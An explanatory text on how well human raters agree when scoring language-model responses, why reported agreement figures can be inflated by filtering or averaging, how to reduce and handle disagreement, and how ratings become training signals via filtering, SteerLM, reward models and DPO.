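In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also collected both ratings and comparisons, to train reward models on each. Three to five raters scored two responses to each prompt on HelpSteer2's five-point scales, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The weighted kappa for these comparisons was 0.489 before any filtering.

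When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases and showed no clear preference in the other 54.5 per cent. Five points are evidently too few to record every difference that people notice. For example, two boiler emails can both deserve a 4, one because it repeats the request and the other because it leaves out the access times, and most tenants might still choose the first.

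Larger differences between responses usually showed up in both ratings and comparisons. Preferences correlated with the gaps in helpfulness scores at 0.90, and 93.4 per cent of strong preferences went with a gap of three or four points. These figures probably overstate how well one person's ratings and comparisons would match, because Wang and colleagues compared averages from several raters after removing the prompts on which raters disagreed most. Their raters also scored both responses immediately before choosing, which would encourage them to choose the one they had scored higher.

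### Why other projects report higher agreement

Filtering out some judgments and prompts can nearly double kappa. Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.489 to 0.843 by keeping only the three most similar judgments for each prompt and dropping the 10 per cent of prompts on which even those three were more than two points apart. They then dropped the prompts whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

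These steps may well produce cleaner training data, but they select for agreement, so the 0.878 describes only the judgments that remained. A project that hires two new raters should expect something closer to 0.489. That lower figure is easily overlooked. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports kappas above 0.8 for every part of its dataset and lists the older dataset at 0.878. The agreement of 0.791 on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings is also partly due to changes that the team made during the project.

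Other high figures come from trained raters who saw responses of very different quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, had 36 people with backgrounds in writing score texts from 1 to 5. Two people scored each text, and their scores had a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. Several features of the project probably helped:

- The raters had training and detailed guidelines, which for one task included a reference text worth 4.
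- The nine texts for a prompt came from different models, and the models in the study ranged from GPT-5.2 to the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.
- Each rater scored all nine texts for a prompt, and could therefore keep the same standard for all of them.

The raters who agreed most with the others also rechecked the scores before publication. If the 0.71 was calculated after that check, it overstates how well the raters agreed on their own. But Feng and colleagues call the figure Cohen's kappa and don't mention weights, and an unweighted 0.71 would indicate stronger agreement than a quadratically weighted one. They report the same number of raters and the same two agreement figures in *HoWToBench*, so the two papers seem to share raters and should count as one piece of evidence.

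The highest figure comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), in which nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. Many of the questions were about facts or mathematics. People can easily agree on whether a one-line answer to such a question is right, and a rater who is consistently harsher than the rest doesn't lower the correlation. Even so, 0.967 is extraordinarily high for people working independently, and it is not a realistic expectation for ratings of emails or essays.

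Tiwari also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, which is for the average of all nine raters. A standard formula shows how averaging raises reliability. If r is the reliability of one rater, then:

> reliability of the average of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.967 and nine raters, the formula gives 0.996. Averaging raises reliability more when raters agree less. Suppose a project's raters have a weighted kappa of 0.48, which is usually close to the reliability of one rater, as the worked examples show. The formula gives 0.65 for the average of two raters, 0.82 for five and 0.89 for nine. A project could truthfully report 0.89 even though any two of its raters often disagreed. The formula also assumes that raters don't share errors, such as rating long responses too highly.

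Averaging scores can also make a new rater look better than the original raters. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from models, compares model judges with the mean of two experts' scores. It warns that a judge can agree with this mean more than the experts agree with each other, because averaging reduces each expert's individual variation. This doesn't mean the judge is better than an expert, and a fair comparison would measure its agreement with one expert at a time.

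### Training and the question asked

Training and calibration, in which raters score the same responses and discuss their differences, don't guarantee high agreement. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, two raters scored 4,134 responses on narrowly defined criteria, using a rubric the team had refined during calibration. They gave the same score 81 to 88 per cent of the time, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* also had several rounds of calibration, but their kappas were only 0.45 to 0.64. They had to judge how well a person handled conflict or managed a project over a whole conversation, and whether there was enough evidence to give a score.

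*Rating the Raters* shows more clearly how much agreement depends on the question, because the same people answered several questions about the same comments. Their alpha was 0.81 for how respectful a comment was, but 0.54 for a question about status. The counseling study found a similar range, with a weighted kappa of 0.675 overall but 0.546 for the criterion called perception. Projects that ask for an overall score for a piece of writing are asking a broad question, and should expect agreement toward the lower end of the published figures.

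One figure for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between responses. An average alpha could result from mild disagreement on every response, or from near-perfect agreement on the plain emails and severe disagreement on the unusual ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) divided the items in three existing test collections by how far human raters agreed on them. Depending on the collection and the criterion, raters agreed only partly on 29 to 60 per cent of items and hardly at all on another 3 to 50 per cent. For every criterion, the two groups together made up more than a third of the items. A project should therefore check which responses its raters disagreed on, as well as the overall figure.

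### How far raters agree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, participants supplied prompts from their own ChatGPT histories and chose between two responses to each. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 51 cases (68 per cent).

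Participants chose the same response again 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This is expected, since close calls are easier to reverse. But the percentages are based on only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

Two people with the same taste can agree only 68 per cent of the time if each is inconsistent. Suppose, ignoring ties, that both prefer the same response in a pair, but each reports that preference 80 per cent of the time and the opposite at random otherwise. They will agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Either person, comparing the same pair twice, will also give the same answer 68 per cent of the time.

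Real raters also differ in taste, so this is an extreme case, but it fits the level of agreement researchers often see. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind RAVEL) cites 66 per cent agreement between people for AlpacaFarm and 63 per cent for MT-Bench, two well-known collections of comparisons.

The same paper tested people's consistency by swapping the order of two responses. On its harder set, where one model had written all six responses to a prompt, the two judgments of a pair conflicted in up to 33 per cent of cases. Comparisons on this set took an average of 10.4 minutes, compared with 7.3 minutes on an easier set with responses from six models of varying strength. The extra time evidently didn't make up for the smaller differences between responses. As models improve and their responses become more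 alike, raters may therefore disagree more often with themselves and with each other.

Both studies used comparisons, and neither shows how often a rater would repeat a score from 1 to 5. A project can measure this with little extra work by mixing twenty or thirty responses a rater has already scored into their work a week or two later, then calculating weighted kappa between the two sets of scores. If raters match their own earlier scores no better than they match each other's, clearer rules about taste won't help much. If they match their own scores far better, they probably have stable but different standards.

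A rater can also be consistent but wrong. Tiwari had two small language models score every response three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Agreement shows that ratings are *reliable*, meaning another rater would give similar scores. It doesn't show that they are *valid*, meaning they measure what the project is meant to measure. If two raters gave a 5 to every email of exactly 120 words and a 1 to all the others, they would have a kappa of 1, but their scores wouldn't show which emails would help a tenant.

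Lee and colleagues showed how the effort to raise agreement can create this problem. Six pairs of researchers, acting as separate research groups, rated replies from the same chatbots. Every pair started with the same one-sentence definitions of three criteria and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate, informative and humanlike it was. After each set of 50 replies, the two researchers in a pair met for half an hour to discuss their disagreements and settle on rules. Lee and colleagues compare these rules to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents.

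Two of the pairs rescored the same 50 replies, in a new order, until their average linear weighted kappa passed 0.7. When they moved to a new set, agreement dropped at first because the new replies included cases that the rules didn't cover, but both pairs reached the target again with fewer repetitions. The other four pairs got new replies every time and never reached 0.7. Repetition seems to have helped researchers settle their rules, though some may also have remembered the scores they had agreed on for particular replies.

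The rules made the members of a pair more alike, but they differed from one pair to the next:

| Criterion | Some pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Scored how specific a reply was | Scored its length and whether its facts were correct |
| Information | Gave a low score to a reply with nothing new | Gave at least a 3 if the reply was relevant |
| Humanlikeness | Ignored the prompt, so a reply that copied a line from it could score highly | Gave a low score to a reply that repeated the prompt |

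If groups make their own rules, two of them could each publish a high kappa for "information" while one measured specificity and the other measured length. A chatbot that did well in one study might then do badly in the other. Pairs of raters who had never spoken to the other pairs agreed with them more on appropriateness than on information. They all took appropriateness to mean that a reply made sense after the prompt, so they needed fewer rules of their own.

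The researchers then gave each pair's guidelines to crowd workers, who first had to pass a test by reaching an agreement of 0.7 with the researchers on a small batch. For the four pairs that never repeated a set, agreement between workers with the same guidelines averaged 0.42 for appropriateness, 0.31 for information and 0.37 for humanlikeness. Between workers with different guidelines, it averaged 0.38, 0.22 and 0.22. Agreement was thus only slightly lower with different guidelines for appropriateness, but the gap was larger for the other two criteria. Even workers with the same guidelines agreed with each other well below the 0.7 required in the test.

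The study is limited because the researchers who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, and they rated short chatbot replies, not longer writing. But the same problem has appeared without a deliberate experiment. Lee and colleagues point to SummEval, in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts also agreed with each other, but the two groups' scores were unrelated. Someone who saw only the crowd workers' agreement would have had no reason to doubt their ratings.

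Raters of the boiler email could make the same mistake. Suppose two of them keep disagreeing about tone, so they agree to count any email containing "please" as polite. Their kappa for tone will rise, but they will also rate a hostile email as polite if it contains "please". A good rule settles disagreements according to what the user needs, such as an email that won't offend the landlord. Outsiders can check this if the raters publish their rules, but not from the kappa alone.

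A project can also test its scores against evidence other than ratings. For example, it could give emails that scored 3, 4 and 5 to tenants who need a repair, and record which ones they send unchanged. If they rewrite the 5s as often as the 3s, the raters have agreed on something that tenants don't care about.

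## Reducing disagreement and deciding what to do with the rest

Raters can agree on the wrong thing, so the people running a project need to know why their raters disagree before trying to make them agree. Suppose one rater gives an email about a boiler a 5 and another gives it a 3. One of them may have skimmed it, or may score everything more harshly. The rubric may not cover the case, or the two raters may want different things from an email. Replacing the rater who gave the 3 would help only if that rater had been careless.

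### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Sign in the data | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater misses obvious faults, or gives the same response different scores on different days | Hidden check items, repeated responses |
| An unclear rubric | Many raters split over the same kind of response, and their reasons rely on different rules | Practice on scored samples, rulings on edge cases |
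| Severity | A rater's scores are lower than other people's but put the responses in much the same order | Balanced assignments, statistical correction |
| Taste | Raters repeat their own scores but differ over which responses are best | More raters, a record of the spread of scores |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express a similar division as a formula:

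> observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + momentary lapse

They also let the true label vary from one annotator to another for tasks on which people can reasonably differ. They tested the approach on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found evidence that difficulty, habits, lapses and personal readings all had an influence.

If every rater scores each response only once, a lapse looks the same as a personal preference, because both appear as a score that is unusual for that rater and that response. Having raters score some responses again helps to distinguish the two, because a preference should persist.

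Taste and unclear prompts seem to cause much of the disagreement about assistants' responses. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of HelpSteer2 prompts on which raters clearly preferred different responses. A case could have several causes. They linked 44 per cent of cases to length, 32 per cent to format, 24 per cent to errors in a response, 22 per cent to an unclear prompt and 22 per cent to aesthetic taste.

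These percentages probably understate carelessness, because a researcher can tell from the text that one response is longer than the other, but not that a rater was tired.

### Hidden check items and repeated responses

A hidden check item is a response with a known score that looks like the rest of a rater's work. It should have a fault that no attentive reader could miss, such as an email that was supposed to mention a broken boiler and doesn't. A rater who gives that email a 5 wasn't reading it. An email on the border between a 3 and a 4 makes a poor check, because an attentive rater could fail it just by having different taste.

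Having raters score some responses twice tests their consistency without requiring a known score. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of how experts judge paintings, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated ten paintings per expert in the rating phase and thirty pairs in a later comparison phase. The experts gave the same answer on 78 to 93 per cent of the repeated pairs. The researchers reviewed the experts who differed most from the group, but kept all of them.

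Disagreement with the group is weak evidence that a rater was careless. A judgment that is out of character for that rater is stronger evidence. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, treats such judgments as the most likely to reflect inconsistency rather than real disagreement. For example, a rater who takes a point off every email that opens with "Hi" has a stable preference, but if the same rater gives a 5 to a hostile email, that rating is probably a slip.

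A project can also ask raters to check their own labels and each other's. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024), whose data Chew and colleagues used, explained their labels and later judged whether each explanation was valid. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. Withdrawing one's own label is good evidence of a mistake, and stronger evidence than rejection by colleagues, who may also reject a sound but unusual reading.

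### Practice samples and rulings on edge cases

For practice, raters can score perhaps twenty emails that experienced raters have already scored, then read the agreed scores and the reasons for them. The pattern of a rater's errors is more useful than how many there are. A rater who scores every email one point too low is too strict, while one who makes mistakes only on emails with invented facts has misunderstood a rule.

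Raters who pass a practice test may still disagree later, as Lee and colleagues' crowd workers did, so projects should keep adding check items after training ends.

A ruling is a written decision on a case that the rubric leaves open, such as whether a blank for the date counts as a fault. The project should send each ruling to every rater and have them rescore the earlier responses it affects. Otherwise, a 4 given before the ruling will mean something different from a 4 given after it. A ruling can also hide a difference in taste. If a project decides that an email always loses a point for opening with "Hi", raters will agree about friendly emails even though tenants and landlords still disagree about them.

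Raters can also influence each other when they discuss scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports that the experts who rated news summaries for SummEval scored everything twice. In the second round they could see each other's first scores, and alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some experts may have noticed faults they had missed, and others may have moved toward the majority. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, likewise warns that higher agreement can mean less arbitrary variation or a loss of meaningful variation. Projects should save the scores from before a discussion, because only those are independent.

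### Correcting for severity

Zhao and colleagues show how much expert raters' scores can differ because some raters are more severe than others, though their experts rated Chinese paintings rather than writing. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, scored 150 works from 1 to 5 on composition, coloration and other aesthetic qualities. They studied reference paintings for the score levels beforehand and could look at them again at any time.

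The specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Each panel saw different paintings, which may explain some of the gap. The specialists also differed in how often they gave a 1 or a 5, from 10 to 81 per cent of their scores. Correcting for severity alone would not remove that second difference.

If a rater who averages 2.30 scored all of model A's emails and one who averages 3.65 scored all of model B's, model B could lead by 1.35 points even if its emails were no better. The simplest remedy is to have each rater score every model's response to a prompt. A harsh rater then lowers all the models' scores by about the same amount.

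When that isn't possible, a project can shift each rater's scores to a common average. Suppose two raters receive random shares of the emails, and their scores average 4.1 and 3.3. Subtracting 0.4 from the first rater's scores and adding 0.4 to the second's brings both averages to 3.7. But the second rater's 5s become 5.4, which is off the scale, and nobody knows which rater had the better idea of what deserves a 5.

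The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids impossible scores by working with odds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version of it to people's ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. For an overall score, the formula reduces to:

> log odds of the higher of two adjacent scores = quality of the response − severity of the rater − threshold between the scores

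Suppose an email's quality is one unit above the threshold between a 3 and a 4. Between those two scores, a rater with severity 0 will choose the 4 about 73 per cent of the time (odds of e to 1). A rater with severity 1 is equally likely to choose either, and one with severity 2 will choose the 4 about 27 per cent of the time. A computer program finds the qualities, severities and thresholds that best fit all the scores together.

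The program needs overlapping assignments. If two groups of raters never score any of the same responses, low scores from one group could come from harsh raters or bad responses. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests collecting perhaps three to five ratings per response, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

They applied the method to ratings from the OpenAI summarization project of 2020, in which 15 raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the models that wrote the summaries.

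Rater severity may explain little of that change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every model's scores. A statistical model that ignored severity but allowed unequal steps between scores had already swapped second and third place. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries, which makes it harder to place the sources on one scale.

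A rater's severity can also change during a project. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual models treat severity as constant, even though raters may drift or react to the responses they have just seen. Comparing each rater's scores on check items from week to week can reveal drift.

### Scores rebuilt from written reasons

Raters may notice the same fault and still choose different scores. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers judged whether models' answers to questions about articles were complete. Five workers read each answer, chose one of four labels from "complete" to "missing all", and explained their choice. In one case, several workers noticed the same omission, but the group disagreed over whether the missing information was major or minor.

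GPT-4 then turned each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that set out how many points to deduct for each kind of omission. Three experts did the same by hand for 145 judgments. On average, GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by 8.1 points. Converting the four labels to fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave a difference of 10.1 points, and using GPT-4 without the rubric gave 12.9.

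Most of the gain came from choosing better numbers for the four labels. When the researchers replaced each label with the average of its rebuilt scores, the error was 8.4, almost as low as when each explanation got its own score.

Agreement between workers stayed at about 0.33, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because the method also separates workers who chose the same label for different reasons. Its main practical advantage is that a project can change its rubric after rating ends and rescore the explanations without rehiring the workers. But the explanations need to be detailed, and they can't reveal a fault the rater never noticed.

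### More raters per response

Averaging several scores reduces the effect of lapses. If the raters are a varied group, it also reduces the effect of their severity and taste. The formula for the reliability of an average, given earlier with the measures of agreement, is called the *Spearman-Brown formula*. A single-rater reliability of 0.465, the kappa that HelpSteer2's raters first reached for helpfulness, can serve as an example.

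At that reliability, 46.5 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses and 53.5 per cent from the raters. Averaging three raters' scores divides the raters' part by three, to 17.8, and leaves the 46.5 unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore 46.5 ÷ (46.5 + 17.8), or 0.72.

| Raters per response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

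The second rater adds 0.17 to the reliability of the average rating, while going from five raters to ten adds 0.08. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula by having two separate sets of 13 people per pair rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, and the two sets of averages agreed at 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, along with the reliability of the averages, which describes the data people will use.

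These gains depend on raters' errors being independent. When a whole group shares a way of judging, its average can be reliable yet barely correlate with another group's. For coherence in SummEval, Narayanan puts the reliability of the average at 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowd workers, but the two averages had a correlation of only 0.04.

The crowd workers' scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Hiring fifty more of them would have made the average more reliable but would not have shown which system wrote better. We can't tell from the study why the crowd workers and experts differed, because the experts also followed a different procedure and saw each other's scores.

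Adding a third rater only when the first two scores are far apart costs less than having five raters score everything. If the first two raters give an email a 2 and a 5 and the third gives it a 4, the average is 3.7. Some projects instead average the two closest scores, which gives 4.5 and discards the 2, although the rater who gave it may have been the only one to notice an invented fact. Somebody should therefore read all three raters' reasons before the project discards any score.

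When only each model's average score matters, adding prompts is usually more informative than adding raters per prompt. Averaging over more prompts also reduces rater error, and it makes the result depend less on the choice of prompts. Several raters per response are worth paying for when individual scores matter, as they do in training data.

### How HelpSteer2 raised its kappa

HelpSteer2 combined most of these remedies. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, had about 200 raters and one score per response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI. At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response.

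The team issued rulings on edge cases, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI removed scores from raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. When a response had five scores, the team kept only the three that agreed most. The average was 3.41 raters per response, so about a fifth of the responses must have gone to five raters.

Finally, the team dropped prompts if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response were still more than two points apart, which removed about 10 per cent of the samples. Over the whole project, it discarded about half of all annotations. Weighted kappa rose for every criterion:

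| Stage | Coherence | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.169 | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.293 |
| After the improvements | 0.387 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.416 |
| After dropping disputed samples | 0.428 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.427 |

Coherence, the criterion closest to writing quality, ended with a kappa of only 0.428, partly because most responses were coherent, which lowers kappa. A project that rates writing by strong models will have the same problem, so 0.428 is a more realistic guide than 0.791.

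The increase in kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 reflects both real improvement and selection. Clearer rulings probably helped raters apply the same standard, but keeping the three closest scores raises kappa even if the ratings don't improve. If five people scored each response at random, with each score from 1 to 5 equally likely, at least three of their scores would be within one point of each other 89 per cent of the time. Keeping the three closest scores for every response would produce a weighted kappa of about 0.82, even though the scores contain no information.

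HelpSteer2's selection was much milder, since most responses never had five scores, but it applied to exactly the responses raters had disagreed on most. Removing raters who often disagreed with others has a similar effect. Some of those raters were surely careless, but others may have had unusual but consistent taste.

The increase in kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 came entirely from dropping samples. The team selected samples on helpfulness, for which kappa rose by 0.085. It rose by 0.078 for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, and by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

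Zhang and colleagues restored the disputed samples and report a weighted kappa of 0.389. They seem to have calculated it from preferences implied by the scores, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.791, but it suggests how much the missing samples matter. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) advises against presenting figures from filtered data as corrected agreement. One annotator in its data gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and the paper could not separate the effect of such sparse labeling on agreement from that of selecting items.

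A project can filter its data and still measure agreement fairly. It can set aside a random sample of responses, have two new raters score each one under the final rubric, and report kappa for all of those scores.

### Averaging, dropping or keeping what remains

Some disagreement will remain after every remedy. Suppose five careful raters give a friendly email about a boiler 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, because two of them consider it too familiar to send. The average is 3.8. A project that keeps only the three closest scores would record a 5 with perfect agreement, while one that keeps all five would record that three raters would send the email and two would rewrite it.

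The argument for averaging is that a developer often needs one number and doesn't know which user will read the response. Jiang and colleagues averaged 25 ratings per response for this reason, even though they were studying how tastes differ. They treated the average as the group's shared judgment and used it to show that reward models favor one response over another when people like both equally on average.

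Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that even a small panel can capture much of a group's view. The ranking from one expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from all five, and the ranking from three had a correlation of 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller panels were part of the larger one. An average score depends on who is in the group, as the SummEval panels show. It may also be a score that no rater thought was right, like the 3.8 for the friendly email.

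Dropping disputed items makes most sense when a single score would favor one side of a disagreement that the project did not mean to judge. Zhang and colleagues looked for such items in WildBench, a test in which a model judge scores responses to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In six unclear cases, one of the models asked the user what they meant, and it lost five times. A model that asks such questions because its developer wants it to would get a lower score for doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people largely agree.

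Dropping disputed items can distort a test of writing. Readers disagree more about stories, jokes and letters than about factual answers, so this policy removes many of the prompts on which style matters most. A project that drops items should report how many it dropped and of what kind.

Those who would keep the spread of scores argue that averaging destroys information. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models and model judges matched people's average ratings less well on responses that divided the raters. They could identify those responses only because they had kept all 25 ratings. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* also recommends recording who gave each score. It found that some annotators readily applied several emotions to a text while others rarely did, a pattern that cannot be seen in a dataset without annotator identifiers. Developers can also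 use the spread in training, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained reward models to predict both the average score and the spread.

The spread of scores is meaningful only when each response has many ratings. Jiang and colleagues needed 18,750 ratings for 750 responses, an average of 25 each. With three raters, scores of 5, 5 and 2 could reflect a minority taste or one rater's mistake, and a model trained on them might learn to reproduce the mistake. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or a different one for each annotator. Averaging is easier to defend if the truth seems shared, and keeping the spread is easier to defend if it seems to differ by annotator.

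Storing every score with an anonymous rater number takes almost no effort, and the project can still average the scores or drop some of them later. It can't recover individual scores from a published average. The average is usually the sensible summary for comparing two models, as long as the same raters scored both. If the models are meant to suit different users, the spread of scores matters more.

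Before doing any of this with the friendly email, project staff should read the reasons the two raters gave for their 2s. If both wrote "too familiar for a landlord", their scores reflect a taste that some tenants share. If they wrote "doesn't give the date", they missed the rule that allows a blank, and staff should ask them to score the email again.

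## Turning scores into a training signal

Once a team trusts its scores, it can use them to change how a model writes. The scores then serve as a *training signal*, which is any number or label used to make some responses more likely than others during training.

Developers need ratings to train a model to write well because a program can't check whether writing is good. In mathematics, a program can compare a result with the right answer, and training can reward every response that passes. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that writing has no such reward, and that human labels are a difficult substitute because judging prose takes expertise.

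A rating also records how good a response is, which a comparison doesn't. A rater may prefer one boiler email to another even if the tenant could send neither. Scores of 2 and 1 would show this, while 5 and 4 would show that both are ready to send.

Finally, a project can use the same ratings in several ways:

| Use | An email that scored 5 | An email that scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best responses | The model learns to imitate it | The project discards it |
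| State the score in the prompt | The model learns to write it when the prompt asks for a 5 | The model learns to write it when the prompt asks for a 2 |
| Train a reward model | The reward model learns to predict a score near 5 | The reward model learns to predict a score near 2 |
| Make pairs | It becomes the preferred response | It becomes the rejected response |

### Keeping only the best responses

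The simplest use is a filter. The model writes responses to many prompts, raters score them, and the project discards everything below a cutoff. The model then trains on the remaining responses as if people had written them as examples. Training minimizes this quantity, which makes each of those responses more likely:

> loss = −(sum of the log probabilities of the kept responses, given their prompts)

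OpenAI used such a filter in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 on responses written by people and on model responses that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality, according to the company's description, which is reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). OpenAI trained the successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning, using reward models trained on comparisons. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also describes this change.

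Filtering needs no second model, and the assistant imitates only text that a person has read and approved. But if one response in ten gets the top score, ten ratings yield only one training example. The assistant also learns nothing from the difference between a 4 and a 1, since the project throws both away. Raters who rarely give the top score contribute few examples, so the assistant learns mostly from the responses that lenient raters scored highest.

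A reward model can extend the filter to unrated responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues recommend training it on ratings, because its predictions then stay on the rubric's scale, so the same cutoff can be used for every prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons can only pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

### Writing to a stated score

SteerLM, a method from researchers at NVIDIA, also uses the low scores. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers first train a model to predict human ratings and use it to label a large collection of prompts and responses. They then train the assistant to write each response given the prompt and the response's scores. The label "quality: 2" might come before the hostile boiler email, and "quality: 5" before the friendly one. When people use the assistant, the developers add "quality: 5" to every prompt. *Steerable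 by Design* (2026) uses this style of training as a baseline and puts a list of attributes and levels before the question.

The best label to ask for is sometimes below the maximum. For HelpSteer2, whose scales run from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues asked for a 4 in helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but a 2 in complexity and verbosity. Asking for a 4 in those two as well gave worse responses.

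The original method never checks whether a response written under the label "5" would earn a 5. Wang and colleagues added such a check in SteerLM 2.0, using Bayes' rule:

> P(response | prompt, scores) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The last term is how likely an ordinary model is to write the response, and the term before it is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response would earn the requested scores. Suppose the assistant writes two equally likely emails, and the reward model estimates their chances of earning the requested scores at 60 and 20 per cent. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives target shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Each email starts with a share of 0.5, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Wang and colleagues did this with ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.

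The method can push a model too far from where it started. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of improbable text. The original SteerLM differs from that version in several ways and may not have this problem.

### Predicting scores and training against the predictions

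Reinforcement learning produces new responses at every step, too many for people to score, so a reward model scores them instead. Developers can fit it to ratings by squared error:

> loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

Wang and colleagues built their reward model by adding a layer to a large language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into five numbers, one for each HelpSteer2 criterion.

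The mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For the friendly email that five raters scored 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the reward model does best by predicting 3.8, so the reward doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

The assistant then trains to maximize this quantity:

> average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model could start producing any odd text that the reward model scores highly instead of ordinary language.

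Reinforcement learning also needs a single reward, so a project that scores several criteria has to combine the scores. Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because these weights best separated good responses from bad ones on a standard test. They gave complexity and verbosity no weight.

### Turning score gaps into pairs

A project can also convert ratings into comparisons by labelling the higher-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the other as rejected. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. They dropped prompts whose two responses tied, which left 7,221 pairs from about 10,100 training prompts, a loss of nearly 30 per cent.

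A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the assistant on such pairs without a separate reward model:

> loss = −log σ(β × (rise of the preferred response − rise of the rejected response))

The "rise" is how much a response's log probability has increased since training began, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's log probability increases relative to the rejected response's.

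Converting scores into pairs loses their absolute level. A pair made from a 2 and a 1 looks the same as a pair made from a 5 and a 4, and the basic version also loses the size of the gap. In early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that comparison-style reward models performed worse when trained on converted ratings than on raters' direct comparisons. They suspect that raters sometimes prefer one of two responses they score equally.

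For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tried three of the four uses with the same reward model. Higher is better in every column:

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 |
| Pairs, in two rounds of DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 |
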